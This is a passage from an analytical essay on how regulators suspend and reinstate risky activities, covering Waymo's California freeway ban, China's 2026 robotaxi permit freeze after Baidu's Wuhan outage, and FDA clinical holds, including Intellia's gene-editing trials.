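The new rules also at least partly address the DMV's dependence on companies for information. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, driverless cars were previously exempt from tickets. The notices give the DMV a record of violations that doesn't come from the company itself.

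Companies must also report more data, including system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. They must report the miles they drive too, so officials can tell whether incidents are increasing per mile or only because the fleet is driving more. But the companies supply all of this data themselves, and one that would withhold the end of a video could also fail to report an incident. A police notice helps only if an officer saw what happened.

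### Waymo

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such incidents happened in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group, restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

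The improvements didn't prevent a different kind of incursion a month later. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, wrote that he "genuinely thought we were about to die" (SFist, 2026).

Waymo gave two possible causes for its cars driving into construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form the company filed with the agency. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car could drive into a construction zone to avoid something the software had wrongly rated as worse.

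On 19 May the committee took the cars off freeways again. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had done this voluntarily, and the recall report also attributes the decision to Waymo. The DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, later referred to "prior restrictions" that followed the May incidents, but didn't say who had imposed them. If the DMV ordered any restrictions in May, they didn't get the publicity of its later ban.

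Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and reported it to NHTSA on 17 June. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymos that could drive themselves on a freeway without a human inside to take over. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and let its remote staff help more when a car entered one.

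Waymo started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first of them received the new software. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. San Francisco and Los Angeles were to follow within days.

A recall of this kind gives outsiders little chance to check the work. When a carmaker recalls an ordinary car, it has to tell the owners, and dealers carry out the repair. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so it had no other owners to notify and used no dealers. It investigated the incidents, decided which vehicles were affected, wrote the new software and installed it.

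The problem came back after about 14 weeks of public rides. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of the second incident, which shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

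The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It found an imminent hazard, citing repeated incursions into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. It did not wait for a collision or an injury, and it acted six days after the first of the November incidents, compared with 22 days for Cruise. The DMV probably acted faster partly because Highway Patrol officers were present at the Interstate 280 incident, so it didn't need Waymo to report that incident.

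The public learned of the ban only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). For six days, passengers had no official warning about a hazard that the DMV had called imminent. A regulator can restrict a robotaxi company by telling only that company, whereas the FAA could never ground an aircraft model so quietly, because every airline that flies it has to know.

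To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. This evidence must cover much more than the incidents on Route 101. The DMV will review it and may keep the ban in place if it finds problems remain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV had given no date for a decision when the ban became public. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect the evidence.

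Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It voluntarily extended California's freeway stop to the areas outside the state, so Texas, Arizona and Florida benefited from California's decision without making their own.

### Freeways or the whole fleet

The break-even rule for stopping a product also applies to stopping part of it. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of scope matters. Suppose that Waymo's service in California is worth $2 million a day to its passengers and the company, and that freeway driving accounts for $300,000 of this. Suppose also that if the cars have a dangerous defect, it causes an average of $1 million of harm a day, all on freeways.

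A whole-fleet stop would cost more than the harm it prevented even if the DMV were certain of the defect. A freeway ban would be worthwhile once the DMV thought the defect at least 30% likely:

p > C / H = $300,000 / $1,000,000 = 30%

A regulator that can only stop the whole fleet would have to let the cars keep driving on freeways. The power to order a partial stop lets it act on weaker evidence.

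The calculation changes if some of the danger is elsewhere. Going from a freeway ban to a whole-fleet stop is worthwhile when

p × harm remaining on other roads > extra cost of the wider stop

In this example, a full stop costs an extra $1.7 million a day, so the harm remaining under a partial stop would have to be very large to justify it. With Cruise, almost any partial stop would have left most of the danger in place, because it came from how the cars behaved around pedestrians, and they meet pedestrians wherever they go.

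Waymo's danger may not be confined to freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) mentions that officials in Austin and at NHTSA have also been looking into Waymos that failed to yield to school buses. Construction cones, police officers holding back traffic and stopped school buses all temporarily change what a car is allowed to do on a familiar road. If Waymo's software is generally bad at detecting such changes, the problem also exists on city streets, where there are roadworks, fire engines and many more people on foot. A freeway ban would then address the problem only where cars drive fastest and failures are most visible.

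Speed is still a good reason to treat freeways differently. A car that enters roadworks at 20 miles per hour has more time to stop than one doing 65, and the workers have more time to get out of its way. A regulator with limited evidence can reasonably restrict freeway driving first, because a mistake there would do the most damage.

Waymo's point that there was no collision or injury on Route 101 is only weak evidence that such incursions are safe. NHTSA counted 13 incursions in April and May, and the three cars in November bring the total to 16. Even if none of them hit anything, the chance of a collision could be quite high. If one incursion in six caused a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 16. The evidence is weaker still because the 16 weren't all independent, since several cars made the same mistake on the same night.

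Waymo's better argument against stopping the whole fleet is that, it says, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, sending half a million weekly trips back to human drivers could injure more people than it protects. But the figure is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones, because Waymo had offered freeway rides for only a few months before the first pause, and most of the miles behind the figure were probably on other roads. A car that is much safer than a human driver overall can still be much worse in one situation, which is a reason to stop it in that situation and let it drive elsewhere.

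A freeway ban creates some safety risk of its own. Passengers who would have taken a freeway instead spend longer on city streets or travel another way, perhaps by driving themselves.

A company that has lost all its driverless business has every reason to fix the fault quickly, while one that still carries half a million passengers a week can take its time. But the lost revenue can also tempt a suspended company to declare the problem fixed too early, so the more a stop costs the company, the more the regulator needs to check the company's evidence for itself.

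### Why the first restriction failed

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and updated the software, but by November they were driving into construction zones again. This might seem to show that partial stops don't work.

But the restriction did work while it lasted, because cars kept off freeways can't drive into freeway construction zones. The failure came afterwards, when Waymo put its cars back on freeways with a repair that turned out to be inadequate. If Waymo had stopped its whole fleet in May and released it in late July with the same software, the three cars in November would presumably have done the same thing. A wider stop would have made a difference here only if it had also led somebody to test the repair more thoroughly.

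Someone other than Waymo needed to decide when the cars were ready. As far as the recall report shows, Waymo imposed the restriction itself and judged for itself when to end it. The November ban gives that judgement to the DMV. This change is easy to underestimate because the cars are off the same roads as before and the company is again working on the same problem.

Two failed repairs should also make the DMV more sceptical of a third than it would have been of the first, and it should ask for stronger proof. In April Waymo changed how its cars responded to closures, but in May they entered construction zones by another route. Waymo then changed the software, and in November the cars entered construction zones again.

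The two repairs also help explain why the DMV banned Waymo from freeways rather than only from freeway construction zones. Waymo can program its cars to avoid closures it knows about in advance, but for the rest it depends on the cars to recognise a construction zone when they reach one, which they had failed to do. An order to stay out of construction zones would therefore not have been safe until the defect was fixed.

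The FAA made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX in 2018, when it relied on pilots to recognise a failure they were likely to find confusing. A partial stop is more dependable if obeying it doesn't require the skill that is in doubt. Suspending freeway driving meets this test well. Freeways are on every map, so a car can stay off them without interpreting cones or signs, and anyone who sees an empty Waymo on one can report it.

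## Stopping one company or a whole industry: robotaxi permits in China

California's orders to Cruise and Waymo each covered a single company. In April 2026, China reportedly stopped issuing new permits to any robotaxi company in the country after more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan. Apollo Go's entire Wuhan service stopped for four months. Its rivals kept their cars on the road but reportedly couldn't add more or enter new cities.

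The government never confirmed the freeze when the news broke, so much of what follows depends on unnamed sources.

### Who grants the permits

China's ministries of industry, public security and transport set the framework in trial rules that took effect on 1 September 2021. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the rules distinguish road tests, in which a company tries out its automated driving on designated roads, from demonstrations, in which its cars also carry people or goods. The ministries' consultation draft, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, let provincial and city authorities write the detailed rules and run the programme.

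Cities have since gone further than the ministries. Shanghai's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021) adds two later stages, demonstration operation and commercial operation. Wuhan has had its own regulation since March 2025. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2025) argues that cities legislated first because conditions weren't yet right for a national law.

Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), sets out how a company moves up the stages. The company first applies to the city's economy and information technology bureau, which chooses the roads, and the traffic police then issue temporary plates. After completing tests and demonstrations, the company can ask for a safety assessment. If it passes, it applies to the transport department to join a "road application pilot", the stage that covers taxi services. The application must include an operating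 plan with the proposed area, routes and number of vehicles.

The transport department also sets the total number of vehicles for each kind of use. A city with these powers can stop the industry from growing by withholding all new approvals, without any emergency power.

The text provides less clearly for stopping cars that already have permission. The transport department can revoke a company's pilot if the company neglects to maintain and inspect its vehicles and this has serious consequences. A company whose cars were well maintained but whose server failed might not meet this condition. The city government can also change which areas and roads are open to driverless cars, which restricts every company that uses them.

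Shenzhen People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected* (2022) require a manufacturer to stop making and selling a product and recall it once the manufacturer confirms a dangerous defect. An operator must stop using the product once it learns of such a defect. The city can revoke a manufacturer's market access if the manufacturer got it by fraud, and can limit where and how approved vehicles operate. The regulations leave accidents during tests and demonstrations to other rules.

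Neither city's regulation contains a procedure for suspending a robotaxi service after an incident, or conditions for reinstating it. However, a national guide for a separate pilot scheme devotes one of its four parts to suspension and exit. The industry ministry wrote the guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, with three other ministries.

### The outage in Wuhan

Apollo Go's largest fully driverless operation in China is in Wuhan, where it covers 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars there began stopping in the middle of the road. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

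FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose robotaxi hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped for good. A message on the screen told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

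The traffic police said that a system fault had probably caused the stoppage and that nobody was hurt. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (Kim, 2026) mentions reports of rear-end collisions as well as the failed emergency calls.

The cars may have stopped by design. Someone in the industry told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that an unexpected condition had probably triggered a safety check, and compared the outage with the one in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos stopped during a power cut. Stopping is sensible when one car on a quiet street meets a situation it can't handle, but it is much less safe when 100 cars stop at once, some of them on elevated roads, because they all need help from the same small group of staff.

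Shenzhen's regulation requires a driverless car to be able to reduce the danger when it fails, for instance by stopping clear of traffic or letting somebody take control remotely. But remote control won't work if the fault has also cut the car's connection.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the cause and pressing the company to fix it, and that they would publish the results.

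It isn't clear whether Baidu or the city decided to stop the service. Customer service described a pause, but Bloomberg's sources later described a suspension during the local investigation. If the city ordered the stop, Baidu needed its permission to return. Baidu could in principle have ended a voluntary stop without permission, though few companies would try that while the transport bureau was still investigating.

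### The freeze and the evidence for it

On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without human intervention (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, carried by The Star). Companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to other cities. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how long the suspension would last.

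This was a refusal to issue new permits, not a suspension as the headline suggested. Pony AI said its robotaxis were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide said much the same about its own service. Pony AI added that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going as planned. This is consistent with the report, since a company can prepare for a city before it has permission to drive there.

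According to the same sources, the industry ministry and two other government bodies had met earlier in April with officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot schemes. They told local governments to review their programmes in full and monitor safety more closely. Reuters also reported an April meeting at which the authorities ordered local self-inspections, but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the freeze. None of the three government bodies answered questions from either news agency.

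| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| System fault on 31 March, no injuries | Police notice |
| Apollo Go stops taking orders in Wuhan on 1 April | The company's customer service |
| City investigation, with results to be published | Transport bureau official speaking to reporters |
| Wuhan service suspended during the investigation | Unnamed sources |
| April meeting and local self-inspections | Unnamed sources, and a separate Reuters report |
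| National freeze on new permits | Unnamed sources |
| Test permits available again in July | A company's announcement of its own permit, and press reports |
| Apollo Go back in parts of Wuhan by 3 August | Press reports and passengers' posts |
| Mandatory safety standard | Industry ministry |

The evidence for the freeze is still fairly good. Bloomberg's account specified what companies couldn't do, and when permits reappeared in July, several outlets treated this as the end of a known halt. But without a published order, nobody outside the government can say exactly when the freeze began or whether every city applied it the same way.

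Official statistics don't settle the matter either. On 27 July, Guo Shougang of the industry ministry announced that China had issued more than 20,000 test licences for intelligent connected vehicles. *Plus de 20 000 licences d'essai pour véhicules intelligents et connectés délivrées* (Le Quotidien du Peuple en ligne, 2026) presents this figure as this year's total. The category is wider than robotaxis, and an annual total can't show whether there was a gap between April and July.

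Bloomberg described this as at least the second freeze after an incident related to Baidu. The earlier one followed protests in Wuhan in 2024, rather than a crash or an outage. Residents feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs to Apollo Go. Regulators stopped approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025.

Chinese regulators have therefore used the same measure once for jobs and once for safety. This may be lawful, at least in Beijing, whose regulation requires the city to keep its technology, industry and employment policies consistent. But it makes an unexplained freeze hard for a company to respond to, because better software might end a freeze imposed for safety but would not end one imposed to protect taxi drivers' jobs.

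### How the permits came back

On 21 July the self-driving company Momenta said it had permission to test robotaxis on Shenzhen's roads, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). The city had recently revised its testing rules and sorted its roads into tiers. Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reports that Momenta was among the first companies to get a new permit after a halt of nearly three months.

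The reopening was limited. Each city had to carry out its own safety review before allowing new tests, and the authorities weren't yet approving commercial services without a human supervisor. A company's wait therefore depended partly on how fast its city finished the review, which has little to do with how safe the company's cars are.

Chinese authorities had resumed issuing permits to carry paying passengers by late October, when the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had received a licence for demonstration operations in Guangzhou. Such a licence is the last major test before full commercial approval, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

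Apollo Go returned to Wuhan quietly. By 3 August passengers could again book its cars in Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily reported that users completed trips in the development zone, while orders in Caidian went unanswered for long periods. The cars ran mainly on simpler suburban roads and were still absent from the busiest central areas. Because a stop in one Chinese city doesn't bind a foreign regulator, Baidu had been able to begin road tests in London in late July, before its return to Wuhan.

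Restarting in the suburbs limits the damage from another outage, because a stalled car there blocks fewer people. It doesn't make an outage less likely if the fault is in Baidu's central servers, as ifeng's account suggests. Making one less likely requires a repair that someone has confirmed works. By early September Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed, so passengers had to trust that the city had seen better evidence.

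The secrecy also weakened the national review. City officials were told to look for similar problems at other companies, but their search is much more useful if they know whether the original problem was a failed server, a bad software update or a lost network connection. When the FAA grounded the MD-11, it could look for other aircraft with a similar engine mounting because it knew which part had come off.

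### A safety standard for 2027

On 4 August, a day after the reports of Apollo Go's return, the industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. Zhang (2026) called it China's first in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles (categories M and N), according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

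CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the standard requires a deactivation override, a way to switch off the automated driving. The standard covers both vehicles that need a human back-up driver and vehicles that don't. An override is most useful when a car keeps driving when it shouldn't. In Wuhan the cars had already stopped, and the problem was getting them moving again. Switching off the automation would have helped only if someone there could then drive the car away, and a robotaxi passenger may not know how to drive.

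The standard will give regulators criteria for assessing a suspended company, which they lacked in April. But it can't have been the test for ending the 2026 freeze, because permits resumed almost a year before it takes effect.

### Whether to stop everyone

The best reason to act against a whole industry is that its members may share a fault. Robotaxi companies face similar problems and often solve them in similar ways, and Waymo's outage in San Francisco suggests that Baidu's cars aren't the only ones that can all stop together. If the companies do share a fault, a regulator who waits for each one to have its own outage allows the same failure to happen several times.

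But a freeze on new permits is an odd response to a shared fault, because the rival cars already on the road would have it too. Under the break-even rule, the probability of a fault that justifies keeping a rival's car off the road is the same for new cars and those already in service. If the fault would cause ten times as much harm a day as the car's service is worth, that probability is 10%. A regulator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a shared fault should therefore refuse the new cars and stop the old ones, while one who thinks the chance is 5% should do neither.

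A freeze makes more sense if the harm grows faster than the fleet. A few recovery staff can clear ten stalled cars, but 100 can block main roads and swamp the helpline. Suppose the harm from an outage rises with the square of the number of cars. If a city lets its fleet grow from 500 to 600, it gets 20% more cars and 44% more harm, so each additional car adds 2.2 times as much harm as the average existing car. If the break-even probability is 10% for the existing fleet, it is only about 4.5% for the additional cars. A regulator whose estimate falls between the two should stop the growth and leave the existing fleet running.

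Stopping an existing service is also more disruptive than delaying a new one, because passengers already rely on it and the company has already hired its staff. This makes a freeze the better choice in more cases.

The argument supports a freeze on adding hundreds of robotaxis to a crowded city. It is much weaker for a newcomer with a handful of test cars, which are too few to block a city like Shenzhen. A safety driver, if there is one, can also move a stalled test car. The freeze reportedly stopped new test projects too, which delayed some of the least dangerous activity in the industry, including work that might have exposed the fault. Regulators did at least resume test permits first.

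The freeze was also too narrow. Reports of Baidu's suspension mention only Wuhan, but the company had hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities. If the fault was in software or servers that all of them used, Baidu's cars in other cities were the most likely in China to fail in the same way, and there was a stronger case for stopping them than for delaying Pony AI.

The freeze also hurt companies that had no incident. Shares in Pony AI and WeRide fell about 2% on the day of Bloomberg's report, while Baidu's fell as much as 3.9%. Pony AI and WeRide are not profitable yet, and both need to expand. An industry-wide freeze may encourage companies to share safety information, because one company's failure can hurt all of them. But it also weakens the reward for being careful, since a company that has spent heavily on avoiding outages waits as long as one that hasn't.

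The lack of a published test for ending the freeze makes this worse. A company that knows the test can start working to meet it, and a safe company can meet it early. Pony AI, for example, could have shown that its cars pull over by themselves when they lose contact with its servers. Without a test, it had nothing specific to prove and no way to leave the freeze before the other companies.

A short general freeze is easiest to justify in the first days, when nobody knows the cause and any company might have the same problem. Once investigators find the cause, regulators can limit the freeze to cars with the same problem, whichever company runs them. In Wuhan's case, that might have meant every car that can't get off the road without help from a remote server. The freeze would have covered Apollo Go in all its cities if its cars there depended on the same servers, along with any rival whose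 cars had the same weakness.

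## Setting the terms of return: clinical holds on drug trials

When the FDA stops a drug trial, it has to write to the company within 30 days to explain why and list the steps the company must take. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the trial may resume. By contrast, Chinese robotaxi companies had no published test to meet before the 2026 permit freeze could end.

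The rules come from section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The FDA's website lists essentially the same grounds and steps today.

### Grounds for a hold

Most new drugs go through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to learn how safe it is. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase 3 they test it in much larger groups.

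The FDA may put a phase 1 trial on hold if it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It may also do so if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, if their brochure on the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risks. Another ground concerns fairness in trials for life-threatening diseases, from which a company generally can't exclude men or women just because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

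All of these grounds still apply in phases 2 and 3, where the FDA can also hold a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A badly designed trial may be no more dangerous for each patient than a good one, but it exposes many people to risk without producing the knowledge that would justify it.

The FDA can put a trial on hold because it lacks the data to assess the risks, whereas the FAA did not treat missing data as a reason to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019. For example, a company's animal studies might not support the dose it wants to give people, or its product might contain impurities that nobody has measured well enough to judge. The company has to show that the risk is reasonable, so the FDA can impose a hold without showing that the drug is dangerous.

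The FDA can put a trial on hold even when the evidence of danger is thin. In February 2025, Moderna disclosed that the FDA had held a phase 3 trial of its norovirus vaccine over a single case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves (BioWorld). In *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004), the FDA explained that even preliminary evidence may justify a hold if it is credible and suggests a substantial risk. The guidance covers doctors who, for example, fail to report life-threatening side effects. Disqualifying such a doctor usually takes many months or years, and the doctor can keep treating trial patients during that time, so the FDA uses a hold to protect them.

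### From first contact to order

The FDA must try to settle the matter with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The company may be able to avoid the hold by supplying a missing analysis or changing its plan.

Two FDA centres handle most of this work, one for drugs and one for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. The biologics centre's procedure, *SOPP 8201* (2026), lets staff skip the discussion if they can't reach the company, or if the company has already stopped the trial for safety reasons and is investigating. The centre added the second exception in 2023.

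Division directors in the FDA's drugs centre can order holds by telephone or in writing but can't delegate this power further, according to the agency's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). In January 2026, the biologics centre stopped requiring staff to notify its senior leadership of holds. The FDA treats a hold as a fairly routine technical decision, which makes it easier to act on modest evidence because nobody has to persuade a political appointee first.

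A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. Few go further, but the gene therapy company Regenxbio sued in November 2019, arguing that the FDA had stopped its work without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

A complete hold stops all the trials under an application. A partial hold can stop one trial, one part of a trial or one participating hospital. It can also block new trials while letting current ones continue. In December 2021 the FDA put a partial hold on a sickle-cell gene therapy from bluebird bio. The hold applied only to patients under 18 (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024, *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*) and lasted a year.

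### People already taking the drug

During a hold, the company can't give the drug to anyone new. Patients already taking it should stop, unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their safety. In some less rigorous studies, the FDA ordinarily closes enrolment but lets existing patients stay on the drug, for instance when it imposed the hold because a competing drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

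Stopping treatment is also risky, because a patient whose cancer is responding to an experimental drug may have no alternative and could relapse without it. The FDA therefore needs to decide separately whether new patients should start the drug and whether current patients should stop. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice from the US National Institutes of Health, urges companies to find out immediately whether treatment can continue, and to plan how they will tell participants, hospitals and ethics committees.

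A drug can also be too dangerous for one group but worth trying in another. In July 2014 the FDA placed a clinical hold on a phase 1 trial of TKM-Ebola, an experimental Ebola treatment, because healthy volunteers who took it had elevated levels of cytokines, molecules that can drive inflammation. A month later, during the West African epidemic, the FDA changed this to a partial hold, which made it possible to treat infected patients with the drug, as *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* recounts.

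A hypothetical example helps explain why this was reasonable. If the drug killed 1% of the people who took it, no healthy volunteer should take it, because a volunteer has nothing to gain medically. But if it also cut an infected patient's risk of dying from Ebola from 50% to 40%, the patient would be much better off taking it. The legal test is whether a risk is "unreasonable", so the same side effects can be acceptable for a patient but not for a volunteer.

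### What the company has to send back

To get a hold lifted, the company must send the FDA a "complete response". The FDA's drugs centre counts a response as complete if it addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, whether or not it resolves them. Only a complete response starts the FDA's 30-day review period. If the response is incomplete, the trial stays on hold, and the drugs centre tells the company within 14 days, or the biologics centre within 30.

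After reviewing a complete response, the FDA can lift the hold, replace a complete hold with a partial one, or keep the hold in place, including because of new problems it found in the response itself. The hold letter gives the company a much clearer target than Waymo or Baidu had, but it doesn't guarantee that the hold will be lifted. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained to Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold, even after three, four or five rounds of questions.

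The FDA also has 30 days to review a new application, and the trial may start if the agency doesn't object in that time. But if it fails to answer a complete response within 30 days, the trial stays stopped until it does. Keeping the trial stopped protects patients when the FDA is slow, but the company bears the cost of the delay. The drugs centre's staff must explain a missed deadline to the company and record the reason, which is a fairly weak incentive to be on time.

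If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the application inactive. Termination is a separate step, equivalent to revocation, and the FDA generally has to propose it first and give the company a chance to respond.

### How often trials stop, and for how long

In fiscal year 2013 the drugs centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The plan for treating and monitoring patients was at least part of the reason for 67 of the holds, product quality for 60 and animal safety studies for 39. Only five of the 67 problems with these plans concerned a danger already seen in people who had taken the drug or a related one. Most of the others involved missing safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving a patient the drug.

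The FDA lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year. Those 64 lasted a median of 111 days, with a range of 32 to 341. If the FDA used its full 30 days to write the hold letter and another 30 to review the response, the company with the median wait took about 51 days to prepare its answer. The median excludes the 61 applications that were still on hold after a year or that the company had withdrawn. Counting all 125, the FDA took most of a year to lift half of the holds.

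Newer figures cover different groups, so they don't form a single trend.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| New applications to the drugs centre, fiscal 2013 | 8.9% on hold within 30 days |
| New cell and gene therapy applications, 2021–2023 | 126 of 585 (22%) on hold within 30 days |
| Applications to the biologics centre, fiscal 2021 | 26% on hold |
| Applications to the biologics centre, fiscal 2024 up to the third quarter | 8.4% on hold |
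| All holds by the drugs centre, fiscal 2022 | 380, of which 121 were partial |
| Cell and gene therapy holds that companies announced, 2020–2022 | About 80% of 33 lifted, after 6.2 months on average |

The data on cell and gene therapy applications come from Outsourced Pharma (2024), a trade publication. The total of 380 comes from Pink Sheet, which called it the drugs centre's highest in 12 years. The biologics centre's rates come from RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The official, Christopher Joneckis, credited the fall to earlier discussions with companies, new internal procedures and staff training.

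In March 2023 two members of Congress wrote to the biologics centre, concerned that it was putting trials on hold over problems it could have settled by talking to the company. Its director, Peter Marks, blamed the growing number of trials, inexperienced companies and applications with key information missing. The centre then ran a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues concluded in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* that the programme had reduced holds on gene therapies, according to Inside Health Policy. This suggests the members of Congress were at least partly right, although a lower hold rate alone can't show whether the FDA solved more problems in advance or let more of them through.

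The 33 announced holds are the closest match to a suspension after an incident, because the most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event. The FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan. But the sample is selective, since the public generally learns about a hold only if the company discloses it. Citeline's *Transparency On COVID Vaccine Clinical Holds Needed, Sharfstein Says* reported an argument by Joshua Sharfstein, a former acting head of the FDA, that the agency should publish its reasons for holding Covid-19 vaccine trials during the pandemic and the data behind its decisions to lift the holds. Other companies could use that information to look for the same danger in their own trials.

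### Intellia's gene-editing trials

On 30 September 2025 a patient in a trial called MAGNITUDE received nex-z, a gene-editing treatment from Intellia Therapeutics. Nex-z uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene in the liver. In some people, the gene's protein forms clumps that damage the heart or nerves. MAGNITUDE was testing nex-z in patients with heart disease, and a smaller trial, MAGNITUDE-2, in patients with nerve damage.

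On 24 October Intellia received a report that the patient had grade 4 liver enzyme levels, the most serious grade short of death, and raised bilirubin, another sign of liver trouble. The trial plan required a pause after such an event, and on 27 October Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced that it had stopped screening and treating patients in both trials. Intellia had agreed to the criteria for a pause before anyone fell ill, so unlike the FAA after the Ethiopian crash, it didn't have to debate whether one case was enough.

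The FDA put both trials on hold on 29 October. The treatments had already stopped, so the immediate effect was to give the FDA control over when they restarted. When Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026, it kept that control.

Nex-z is a one-time treatment, so no patient needed the FDA's permission to keep taking it, but a hold couldn't undo the treatment. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) gives the company's estimate that 450 people had already received it. Those people needed the company to keep monitoring them.

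The patient later died. On 27 January 2026, 90 days after the hold began, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced that the FDA had lifted it for MAGNITUDE-2. On 2 March, after 124 days, the company announced that the FDA had also lifted the hold on the trial in which the patient had died.

MAGNITUDE resumed on stricter terms. Intellia now excludes patients who have certain liver problems, recent cardiovascular instability or a heart that pumps out less than 25% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. In both trials, it monitors liver enzymes more closely and gives doctors guidance on treating liver reactions with steroids. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI called these changes "modest" and noted that the cause of the liver damage was still unknown, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials*.

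The 737 MAX, in contrast, returned only after Boeing had repaired a fault that investigators understood. Intellia's terms are meant to keep the most vulnerable patients away from the treatment and to catch liver damage in others while doctors can still treat it. Such terms may be the best option when the cause is unknown, but it is hard to verify that they work. If this was the only such death among about 450 patients, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18,000 to one in 80. Even if the new safeguards did nothing and the risk stayed at one in 450, there would be a 37% chance of no deaths among the next 450 patients. Around 1,350 patients would have to be treated without a death before anyone could be reasonably confident that the risk had fallen.

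A trial is still a good place to take this risk, because the patients have agreed to an experiment, their doctors know what to look for, and the FDA can stop the trial again by telephone.

### Drugs already on sale

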